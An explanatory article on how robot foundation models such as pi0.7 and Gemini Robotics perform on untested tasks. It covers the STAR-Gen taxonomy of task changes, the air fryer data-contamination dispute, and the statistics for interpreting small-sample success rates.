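# How robot foundation models perform on tasks they were not tested on, and how to estimate it

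## What robot foundation models are and why they are asked to do untested tasks

A robot foundation model is a single trained model that controls a robot across many tasks, which a person specifies in everyday language or with images. Traditionally, engineers trained or programmed a separate controller for each robot and each job. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was an early example of a robot foundation model. As of late 2026, several companies have models that will attempt many household and workshop chores, from folding a shirt to tying a bow on a gift box.

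Developers test such a model on a fixed list of tasks, called the evaluation suite, and publish how often it succeeded. Owners then ask for tasks that are not on the list. A task outside the suite is untested, even if something like it appeared in the training data. Someone has to judge, preferably before the robot moves, how likely it is to succeed at such a task and how bad a failure would be. The published success rates provide only part of the information needed for that judgment.

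### From an instruction to a movement

Roboticists call the trained controller a policy. It takes in what the robot's sensors currently register and puts out the next movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's joint positions. $A_t$ is an "action chunk", the next $H$ movement commands. The policy is a probability distribution over chunks, so the robot can move somewhat differently each time it gets the same instruction in the same kitchen.

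π0.7, a model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, gives an idea of the quantities involved. As Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe it, the loop runs like this:

1. Up to four cameras (one in front, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear) supply images, including up to six frames from the preceding seconds. The joint positions and the text of the request go in with them.
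2. A vision-language network of about 4 billion parameters processes these inputs. A smaller network attached to it starts from random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into 50 successive commands.
3. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the robot uses a third to a half of it.
4. While the arms are still moving, the model computes the next chunk from newer images, and the cycle repeats.

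For a long job, a second policy breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". A person can also supply the steps.

The policy receives new images several times a second, so it has a chance to correct a small slip. It can also make things worse, because each chunk starts from wherever the last one left the objects, and that arrangement may be unlike anything in the training data. This basic loop never compares the request with the list of tested tasks, so the policy will output 50 commands for any text.

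### Training data and fine-tuning

Much of a policy's skill at moving comes from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded commands more probable, given the images and the task instruction.

Training datasets have grown quickly. RT-1, Google's 2022 model, learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled by 21 institutions, holds more than a million from 22 types of robot. Developers of the larger models now tend to measure their data in hours. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours for π0 (an ancestor of π0.7) and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA. Remote-controlled demonstrations are slow to collect, so developers add videos of people working, data from simulated robots, captioned web images, and recordings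 of the robot's own earlier attempts.

Some of those attempts are failures. Ai and colleagues had annotators score the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes, and they gave the model these labels during training. When running the model, they always request quality 5 and no mistakes. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* instead describes training on recordings of physical activity in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere, with no simulation.

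Training datasets are now so large that even the developers don't know everything a model was trained on. An unseen task is one that was absent from training, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say definitively which of their tasks are unseen. The data may include a related skill under another label, or incidentally as part of a different task.

Fine-tuning is further training of the general model on data from one task, robot or evaluation suite. It can require little data. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind adapts its on-device model to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Generalist AI fine-tunes GEN-1.5 on five minutes of demonstrations. A revised fine-tuning method raised the average score of OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a widely used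 set of simulated tasks.

Fine-tuning produces a different policy, so a score measured after fine-tuning on the test tasks is poor evidence of how well the general model works zero-shot, meaning without demonstrations of the task or further training on it. An owner who asks a robot for something new is usually relying on zero-shot performance.

### VLAs, world action models and agents

Most current robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it to output robot commands. The web training gives the VLA a broad vocabulary, so users can name objects that appeared in no robot demonstration, but the model may recognise an object without being able to handle it. When Physical Intelligence removed the web data from the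 training of an earlier model, π0.5, performance fell mainly on objects missing from the robot data, and Kadam and Parsa note that the effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

A world action model predicts how the scene will change as well as which movements to make. In the notation above, it learns

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

where $O_{t+1:t+k}$ stands for the next $k$ camera frames, or compressed versions of them. Developers mostly start from a model that generates video. DreamZero, for example, has 14 billion parameters and predicts a short stretch of video together with the matching movements. After the robot has moved, the system swaps the predicted frames for real ones, so that errors in the prediction do not pile up. Kadam and Parsa describe a trade between the two families: VLAs are better at following language, while video-based models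 have learned more about how things move.

The similar term "world model" is narrower. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, defines it as a model that predicts what will happen, typically given an action, and that does not control anything by itself. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can use images of the desired next state generated by a separate world model.

In the third arrangement, a general language model plans the task and calls robot skills as tools, much as a software agent calls a search engine. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) formalizes this as a loop in which the agent calls a VLA, the VLA runs for a limited time and returns feedback, and the agent uses the feedback to choose the next call. The system in *Harness VLA* (2026) uses a similar loop but uses the VLA only for phases with a lot of physical contact.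 In an older variant, the language model writes a program that coordinates perception and motion functions. In Google DeepMind's own products, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress.

An agent can fail because its plan gives the VLA the wrong step, or because the VLA lacks a skill that a sensible plan requires. An estimate of the agent's performance needs to account for both.

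### How developers test them

Researchers usually evaluate a robot foundation model by choosing some tasks and running repeated trials of each. In each trial, they set out the objects, give the robot an instruction, let it try, and record whether it succeeded. They then put everything back for the next trial. The task success rate is the number of successful trials divided by all trials of that task, so four successes in five trials is a rate of 80%.

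Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* that the tasks are typically short pick-and-place jobs for a robot arm. The tasks they gathered from published work on OpenVLA include moving a salt shaker onto a plate, moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot and stacking cups.

For longer jobs, researchers often use a progress score, which gives partial credit for the steps the robot completed. Ai and colleagues report success rates for making espresso and building boxes, and progress scores for making a peanut butter sandwich and taking out the trash. One of their tests has 14 scenarios across four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario gives the robot three to six instructions in a row.

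Simulated suites cost less to run. RoboCasa has 100 kitchen tasks and RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 for two-armed robots. Kadam and Parsa find that the field has no agreed standard, and that tests on real robots differ so much between laboratories that their results are rarely comparable.

### Why requests go beyond the tests

The operator of a conventional industrial robot chooses from programs that somebody has written for it, but the user of a robot foundation model can type any request. "Put the mug on the shelf" may be on the tested list and "put the vase on the shelf" may not, but they are the same kind of request to the user, and the robot will start on either. Sheidlower and colleagues expect that users "will inevitably" ask for tasks that nobody has trained or evaluated the model on.

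The makers encourage it, because versatility is what they are selling. Three models stand out in late 2026:

- **Gemini Robotics 2.5**, a VLA from Google DeepMind, is meant to run any type of robot, from a pair of arms to a full humanoid. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page, promises a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before".
- **π0.7** is meant to work without fine-tuning, in unfamiliar homes and on robots that have no data for the task. Ai and colleagues look forward to models that a user could "simply prompt" instead of collecting data for each new job.
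- **GEN-1.5**, from Generalist AI, can take a demonstration of a few seconds as its prompt and try the task at once. The company sums up the promise of the whole field as getting a robot "to do any task almost immediately", though it describes the tasks it has tried so far as simple and short.

Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, said that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Some customers choose accuracy. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that humanoids running the Gemini models at two Mercedes-Benz plants pick loose parts out of bins and arrange them on trays in the order the production line needs. A manufacturer can test that one job thoroughly, but a household has too many different jobs to test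 each one this way.

A developer could not test every task a household might ask for, because each action can be combined with many objects and places. Suppose a home robot can perform 50 actions (pick up, pour, wipe, fold and so on) on 500 objects, with 100 places to put or use them. That makes 50 × 500 × 100 = 2.5 million tasks. Ten three-minute trials of each task would take 1.25 million hours. One robot working day and night would need about 143 years, not counting time to reset the scene between trials.

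Many of the combinations make no sense. If only one in a hundred does, 25,000 tasks remain, and the robot would need about 17 months to test them. But the count leaves out the lighting, the clutter, the wording of the request and the kitchen itself, and testing in ten kitchens multiplies the work by ten. A large fleet would finish sooner, but models change quickly, and a success rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026 and had released version 2.5 by November. According to Infobae, the evaluation of Gemini Robotics 2.5 covered more than 200 tasks. That is a broad suite, but it would be less than 0.01% of the 2.5 million combinations.

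A robot's performance on untested tasks may still be predictable. If success with mugs reliably carried over to bowls, jars and vases, a few hundred well-chosen tests could replace millions. Only experiments can show how far success carries over.

### What a failed attempt costs

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer in text, the reader can check it, ignore it or ask again, though this protection is weaker when the chatbot can act through the user's accounts. A robot carries out commands almost as soon as its model computes them, and it can't undo damage such as a broken vase. Even a harmless failure can make the next attempt harder, for example if the robot tips over a glass and spills the water.

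Sheidlower and colleagues use the vase to show why a good estimate is useful. If the success rate for putting it on a shelf is very high, the owner can let the robot do it unsupervised. If the rate is very low, the owner may watch closely, teach the robot further or decide against the attempt. Knowing how the robot tends to fail also helps, because an owner who expects it to drop the vase can be ready to catch it.

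The same probability of success can therefore justify different decisions. A 90% chance is plenty when the robot is handling a sponge but may be too low when it is handling an heirloom. A robot that refused every untested request would avoid the breakages but lose most of the versatility that makes it worth having.

The robot also shares the room with people. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect when a person comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. This lowers the risk of hitting a person, but it doesn't protect objects such as a vase.

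## Comparing a request with what was tested

Published results help with a new request only if someone can describe how the request differs from the tasks in the evaluation suite. Roboticists have lacked a shared way to do this. Each research group tested its own set of changes, such as unfamiliar objects or extra clutter, and used its own names for them. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common scheme called ★-Gen (or STAR-Gen).

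### Visual, semantic and behavioural changes

The scheme compares the requested task with a base task, which for an owner would be the closest task in the suite. The comparison covers the policy's inputs (images and language) and the movements it must output.

- A change is visual if the camera images at the start of the task are different.
- A change is semantic if the instruction is different.
- A change is behavioural if an expert would have to move the robot differently to succeed.

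Gao and colleagues also define these formally. They describe a task $\tau$ by its range of starting arrangements, its instruction $\ell_\tau$ and a rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a base task $\tau$ and an altered task $\tau'$, the conditions are

$$\text{visual: } p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau'}(o_0) \qquad \text{semantic: } \ell_\tau \neq \ell_{\tau'} \qquad \text{behavioural: } \pi_E^{\tau} \neq \pi_E^{\tau'}$$

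where $p_\tau(o_0)$ is the distribution of the first camera images and $\pi_E^{\tau}$ is the policy of an expert who succeeds at the task.

One change can meet several of these conditions, which gives seven categories. Here they are for the base task "put the carrot on the plate":

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual | The kitchen light is dimmer |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate", with the same carrot |
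| Behavioural | The carrot looks the same but is wet and slippery |
| Visual + behavioural | The carrot lies at a different angle |
| Semantic + behavioural | "Put the carrot in the sink", with the sink already in view |
| Visual + semantic | "Put the purple carrot on the plate", where the tested instruction named an orange one |
| All three | "Put the zucchini on the plate", with a zucchini in place of the carrot |

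Gao and colleagues divide these categories into 22 finer "axes". The visual category, for example, has separate axes for image quality, background, the appearance of the objects involved and camera position. The purely behavioural axes cover properties that don't show up in a camera image, such as an object's weight. These are easy to overlook because a full thermos looks the same as an empty one.

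### Six requests that depart from a tested task

Suppose the suite includes "put the cup on the plate", and the developer tested it with an empty, upright cup and a white plate. An owner might ask for any of the following:

1. The owner gives the same instruction, but the plate is blue. The robot needs the same movements, so the change is visual.
2. The owner says "set the cup down on the plate". The scene and the movements stay the same, so the change is semantic.
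3. The owner gives the original instruction, but the cup is lying on its side. The images differ and the robot needs another grasp, so the change is visual and behavioural.
4. The owner says "put the cup in the sink", and the sink was in view all along. The words and the movements differ, so the change is semantic and behavioural.
5. The owner says "put the wine glass on the plate", with a glass in place of the cup. The glass looks different, has a different name and needs a gentler grip, so the change falls under all three headings.
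6. The owner says "put the cup in the dishwasher". The robot may have to open the door, pull out the rack, turn the cup over, find a free slot and close everything again. ★-Gen is mainly for single changes to short tasks, so no one label fits. The best approach is to break the request into steps and compare each step with the nearest tested task.

The list runs from small departures to large ones, but that isn't necessarily the order of difficulty. A policy might handle the wine glass but fail on an unfamiliar verb. Assigning some labels also takes judgement about whether an expert would move differently.

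Even if the owner repeats the tested instruction word for word, the lighting and counter height in the owner's kitchen will differ from the laboratory's, and the camera's view probably will too.

### How models coped with each kind of change

Gao and colleagues used the scheme to test three open VLAs: OpenVLA, a smaller model called MiniVLA, and an independent reimplementation of π0. They worked in a copy of a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They trained each model on Bridge V2, then on a mixture of Bridge V2 and 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each of four base tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and flipping a pot upright. Each model then attempted each base task and each of 55 altered versions five times, for 885 trials across the three models.

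The models performed poorly under most kinds of change. They generally did better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new movements, except when the camera had moved. They were mostly weak on semantic changes, which included different verbs, typos, references to an object's colour, and the words "in" and "on". This weakness is surprising, given how much text their language models were trained on.

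A larger language model made only a modest difference. OpenVLA, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, averaged 35% on semantic changes. A version of MiniVLA whose language model has half a billion averaged 18%, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Gao and colleagues suggest that better language labels on the robot data may help more.

They also checked whether models that did better than others on one axis tended to do better on another. The average correlation was 0.84 within the visual category, −0.07 within the semantic category, and 0.02 between categories. These figures are rough because there were so few models. If they hold up, knowing which model copes best with a blue plate would not help an owner choose the one that copes best with typos, and knowing which copes best with typos would be little help in choosing one that copes well with synonyms.

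In a second set of tests, Gao and colleagues ran 390 trials of harder tasks, such as folding a dress, on a two-armed robot called ALOHA 2 and scored the robot's progress. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a 2025 VLA from Google DeepMind, consistently outscored another π0 reimplementation and a conventional multi-task policy. It still worked when the researchers translated the instruction into another language, while the other two failed almost entirely. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but the result suggests that VLAs are not inherently weak with language. The newer π0.7 also follows unusual phrasing better than its predecessors.

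An owner can also use ★-Gen as a checklist for what a published evaluation left out. Gao and colleagues count seven axes in the original evaluation of π0, none of them purely semantic. That evaluation therefore did not measure how π0 responds to "set the cup down on the plate" after training on "put".

### What "unseen" can mean

★-Gen compares a request with a tested task. Whether the training data included something similar is a separate question, and calling a task "unseen" or "new" can mean several things.

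A model may be able to do a task it was not tested on. For example, a model trained on hundreds of hours of dishwasher loading may well succeed at it, even if its developer never published a score for that task.

In the stricter sense, a task is new if it is missing from the training data, which depends on how finely one divides tasks. If the data show a robot putting a red mug on a shelf, few people would call doing the same with a blue mug a new task, but a wine glass is harder to classify. The answer also depends on the robot. Ai and colleagues call π0.7's shirt folding on a large industrial robot zero-shot because they had no folding data from that robot, although they had plenty from smaller ones.

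A task can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Ai and colleagues collected demonstrations of moving food from a fridge to a microwave but none of the reverse, which was a new task even though opening the doors and carrying the plate were familiar. Familiar parts can even cause errors. If the robot always does the same thing in a certain scene, a model trained on those recordings may ignore the instruction and repeat that behavior.

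Outsiders can rarely tell which meaning applies. They can search public datasets such as Bridge V2, but companies often keep their data private, as with the thousands of hours of demonstrations behind the ALOHA 2 tests. Even a developer with full access may need a long search to find where a skill came from, as Physical Intelligence did with a task involving an air fryer.

### π0.7 and the air fryer

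Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could operate kitchen appliances for which the company had collected no demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues gave one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it inside and closing the air fryer, but did not score cooking.

Ai and colleagues reported in the company's announcement that the robot, given only the request "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", completed only part of the task after a few false starts. A person then coached it one short instruction at a time, beginning with "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand". The robot did much better with coaching, and better still when a separate world model supplied images of what each step should achieve. The older models π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with coaching because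 they could not follow the instructions well enough.

The company then used the coaching instructions to train the policy that breaks a job into steps. With instructions from this policy, the robot performed about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements by remote control. But the unfinished attempt is the relevant evidence for an owner who types a single sentence into a model without that extra training.

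The wording of instructions can determine whether a robot completes a task. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* describes another test in which the robot failed repeatedly when given imprecise instructions, but completed the task when the engineers spelled out each step. Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the researchers, described raising the success rate by rewording the instructions, without changing the model or its data. Clubic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but anyone quoting a success rate for π0.7 should include the instructions the robot received.

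The air fryer result led to a dispute about how new the task was. After a lot of searching, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer in a home. It also found a related recording of a Franka robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. Ai and colleagues call these examples "quite different" from what the robot did in the test. They conclude that π0.7 recombined skills from various tasks, probably with the help of knowledge from the web. They compare this to a language model that can translate English into French and can write JSON, a data format, and so can produce a French translation in JSON.

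The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objects that the DROID clip, in which the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, is very close in structure to the sweet potato task. It likens this to data contamination in language models, where test questions or near copies of them appear in the training text.

Ai and colleagues had already addressed the general point in the company's paper. They accept that π0.7 may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills and behaviours from other situations, and they argue that this is the essence of compositional generalization. They add that the practical benefit to the user is similar whether or not the model is remixing.

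The object and the robot in the clip were different from those in the test, and π0.7 also had to close the drawer, so the model did more than replay a recording. Ai and colleagues had also kept the robot's own attempts at such test tasks out of the training data. But the clip makes it hard to treat the air fryer as a clear case of a task "never seen" in training, the phrase used in the announcement. Even with that clip in the data, the robot could not finish the job from a one-sentence request.

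The company's answer is good enough for someone who wants an air fryer loaded, but it is less helpful for predicting how the robot will do with a waffle iron. If π0.7 depended on the DROID clip, its success with the air fryer is a poor guide to how it will do with an appliance that appears in no recording. If it relied on general skills such as opening, grasping and closing, it might do about as well with the waffle iron.

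The company could test this by removing the air fryer recordings, retraining the model and trying again. In a broader experiment, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks, which hurt performance on several other new tasks far more than removing a random 20% did. Varied data evidently help with new tasks, but the experiment does not show how much the air fryer clips contributed.

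### Measuring how alike two tasks are

To predict a robot's performance from the most similar tested task, a person or a program first has to pick that task. Sheidlower and colleagues needed pairs of similar tasks for their study of how people interpret success rates, so they tried several ways of matching 16 tasks from three published evaluations.

One was to compare text embeddings. A language model turns each task description into a list of numbers, or vector, so that descriptions with related meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the closeness of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

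$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This measure takes little compute and works for any request, but it compares only the words. "Put the cup on the plate" has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, whether the cup is upright, on its side or full of tea. The measure may also rate "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" as similar, although the movements are opposite.

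Another method was to ask a language model which tasks are alike. The model can use general knowledge, for instance that a wine glass breaks more easily than a mug. If it is given only the task descriptions, it has no information about the layout of the scene. It also lacks information about a particular policy's weaknesses, such as a tendency to lose its grip on smooth objects, unless someone provides it.

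Sheidlower and colleagues found human coding to be the most consistent method. Three members of their laboratory, who did not know what the study was about, read the task descriptions and watched videos of successes and failures. For each task, they independently chose the other task that required the most similar robot skills, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Consistent matches do not necessarily predict performance well. The coders paired moving a can of soup to the refrigerator with moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The same model succeeded four times out of five with the soup and once out of five with the tea. The movements are similar, but the robot's typical mistake with the tea was to reach for the wrong object. A comparison of skills can easily miss this kind of problem. ★-Gen would at least have shown that the images and the instruction had changed as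 well as the grip.

Sheidlower and colleagues list the success rate and closest match for all 16 tasks, so readers can calculate how well the matches predict success rates. On average, a task's success rate differed from its match's by 30 percentage points. Guessing the average success rate of the other 15 tasks each time would have been more accurate, with an error of 20 points.

This is a harsh test of the method because each rate comes from only 5 to 12 trials, and the coders had so few tasks to choose from that they matched wiping a cutting board (100%) with pushing down a toaster lever (20%). More than half of the matches paired tasks that different models had attempted. In the seven matches where the same model attempted both tasks, the average gap was still 27 percentage points.

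## What a published success rate says about another task

Suppose an owner wants a robot to put a vase on a shelf. The closest task in the evaluation suite is putting a mug on a shelf, and the developer reports that the robot succeeded in 80% of trials. That figure can mislead the owner in two ways. If the developer ran only a few trials, the robot's true success rate with the mug (the share of trials it would succeed in over a very long run in the same conditions) may be far from 80%. Even if the developer measured that rate accurately, the vase may be harder to put on a shelf than the mug.

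### Checking what the figure measures

Testers do not always agree on what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three people watching called this a failure, and the third called it a success. In another of their tests, an attempt succeeded if an energy bar ended up on a wooden tray, even if the robot had knocked into other things on the way. An owner with a vase on the same table would count some of those attempts as failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on multi-fingered robot hands, reports that changing the numerical thresholds for success can shift the success rate of DexTrack, a controller, by nearly 20 points on the same attempts.

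According to the same survey, Physical Intelligence ran ten trials per task for π0, and Google DeepMind ran 20 per task for the first Gemini Robotics model. Of the survey's 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 don't report the number of trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number for general-purpose policies at fewer than 15 per task.

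A published success rate also depends on who chose the tasks and the starting positions within each task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Their overall rates were 72% and 80%, but a tester who had used only the three easy positions would have reported 100% for both. People who collected the demonstrations know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well, which is why Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone else run the evaluation.

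The 80% is also weaker evidence about the vase if the developer fine-tuned the model on the mug task before testing it.

The last check is whether the figure is a success rate or a progress score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had three policies pick up a spatula with each arm, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate. They recorded each step separately, so a reader can calculate both kinds of figure. The progress scores below give one point for each of the five steps.

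| Policy | Trials | Flipped the pancake | Lifted it | Put it on the plate | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 83% | 93% |
| B | 17 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 65% | 86% |
| C | 23 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 17% | 68% |

Policy C's progress score is about four times its chance of serving a pancake, so reading the score as a success rate would overestimate how often the robot succeeds.

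Progress scores carry information that success rates lack. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) points out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and a robot that never moves both have a success rate of 0%. Results for individual steps can also help predict how a robot will do on a new task. Policy C is reliable until it has to lift the pancake, so it might do well at a job that involves flipping but no lifting. Developers can publish both figures, as *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, does for its real-robot tasks.

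### The error from a small number of trials

To work out the likely error, statisticians usually treat each trial as an independent event with the same chance of success, $p$. The probability of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ trials is then

$$\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses this formula to find the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the robot succeeded $s$ times, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

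$$\sum_{k=s}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k} p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is about 44% to 97%. A robot with a true rate of 44% would be lucky to get 8 or more out of 10, and would do so in only one set of ten trials in 40. A robot with a true rate of 97% would be equally unlucky to get 8 or fewer. The same 80% is much more informative when it comes from more trials:

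| Result | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Halving the width of a success rate's confidence interval takes roughly four times as many trials. Even 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

The "95%" means that if many laboratories tested robots and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate of the robot tested. Strictly, this is different from a 95% probability that one particular robot's rate lies between 44% and 97%. That probability requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot policies, uses the common assumption that all rates were equally likely. After 8 successes in 10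 trials, that assumption gives a 95% range of about 48% to 94%. The Wilson interval, an approximation that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates for every possible result out of ten, gives 49% to 94%. The choice of method matters much less than the number of trials.

These calculations are valid only if the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, list two practices that violate these requirements: running trials until enough have gone well, and testing while the light changes at sunset. *Physical AI* (2026), a broad survey, notes that trials that share a setup or an operator may also be correlated. Ten correlated trials provide less information than ten independent ones, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

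An interval also applies only to the conditions of the test. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when they added objects that were not red, but in only 4 of 50 when they added another red object, where it often failed because it did not grasp the cup. Fifty trials are enough for a fairly narrow interval, but the interval from either test would be far from the success rate in the other.

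The change in conditions can be hard for a person to notice. One of the shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all eight new trials from the same positions. If its true success rates had not changed, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been less than one in 4,000.

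### The average of a suite and the rate on a new task

Developers often average results over many tasks, and this average can be fairly precise even if the rate for each task is not. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark with ten trials per task, the error on a single task's success rate is about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, while the error on the average over all tasks is much smaller. But an owner who wants a robot to do a new task needs to know how far the success rate on a single task may be from the average, and that difference can be large even when the average is exact.

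The 16 published success rates that Sheidlower and colleagues collected make the difference clear. Their mean is 66%, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 23 points. The standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{23}{\sqrt{16}} \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

So the 16 tasks let us estimate the average success rate across the wider pool of similar tasks to within about 6 points, or about 12 for 95% confidence. The success rate on a new task from that pool could be much further from the average.

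A beta distribution can describe how far. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a shape that depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To match a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ (the square of the standard deviation), one sets

$$\alpha = m\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1\right) \qquad \beta = (1-m)\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1\right)$$

With $m = 0.66$ and $v = 0.23^2$, the parameters are about 2.1 and 1.1. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 17% to 98%. Based on this distribution alone, the owner would learn almost nothing from the average about how reliable the robot will be at the new task.

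But the range is too wide, because some of the variation between the 16 rates is luck. Eleven of them come from only five trials each. A robot with a true rate of 66% would succeed at most twice in five trials more than a fifth of the time, so the published rates would differ even if all 16 tasks were equally hard. For a task with measured rate $\hat{p}$, the variance due to luck is about $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of trials. This averages 0.034 over the 16 tasks, which is roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.055. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 15 points and narrows the beta distribution's central 95% range to about 35% to 90%, which is still wide. These figures are also rough, because there are only 16 tasks.

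For one attempt at a task drawn at random from the pool, 66% is still the best estimate of the chance of success, because the easy and hard tasks average out. The range matters more if the owner plans to give the robot the same job permanently, because its success rate on that job might stay at nine in ten or at only one in three.

All of this assumes that the new task is like a random draw from the pool, which real requests are not. Developers tend to test tasks that resemble their training data and that they expect the robot to have some chance of completing, while owners ask for whatever they need done in their own kitchens. The pool of 16 also excludes any task at which the robot had always failed, because Sheidlower and colleagues needed a video of it succeeding at each one. An owner's request may well be such a task, so even the wider range of 17% to 98% could be too optimistic. The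 owner may also know something specific about the request, such as that the vase is heavy and slippery, which makes the pool's average less relevant.

Running more trials of the same tasks would not solve this problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly notes that the precision of a claim about unseen objects depends mainly on the number of objects tested. The survey estimates that it takes 93 objects to measure average success on unseen objects to within 10 percentage points. Of the 40 papers that report how many unseen objects were tested, half report ten or fewer.

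### Requests with several steps

Many household jobs combine several tasks that a developer may have tested separately. If a job has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. For a 90% chance of finishing the whole job, each step would need a success rate of about 98%. The progress score would be about 74% if a failed step ends the attempt and each step counts equally. So a developer could describe the same robot as 90% successful per step, 74% on progress or 59% successful overall.

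The steps of a real job are rarely independent, so to get the chance of finishing the job, multiply the chance of each step *given that the robot has completed the earlier ones*. For policy C and the pancake, this gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/23 × 4/5, or 4/23. Published rates for single tasks usually come from trials in which a person has set out the objects neatly. In a longer job, the robot starts each step from wherever it left things. If it puts a cup down at an awkward angle, the next grasp may have much less than a 90% chance of success, and the chance of finishing the job will be lower than the 59% expected from five independent steps at 90% each.

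The success rate for the whole job can also be higher than 59% if failures tend to happen together. Suppose that glare from a window makes every step fail on one day in ten and that the robot never fails otherwise. Each step then has a 90% success rate, and so does the whole job. Retries can also raise the rate. If the robot can notice a failed step and try it once more with the same 90% chance, the rate per step rises to 99% and the rate for all five steps to 95%. This only works when the first failure leaves the object intact and within reach.

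### Advice on reporting results

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend defining success in writing before the test and having someone other than whoever wrote the definition score the attempts. They also recommend that testers match the starting positions by overlaying an earlier image on the camera view. Testers comparing policies should alternate between them without knowing which one is running. Reports should give the number of successes and trials as well as the percentage, describe how the robot failed, and include a statistical analysis.

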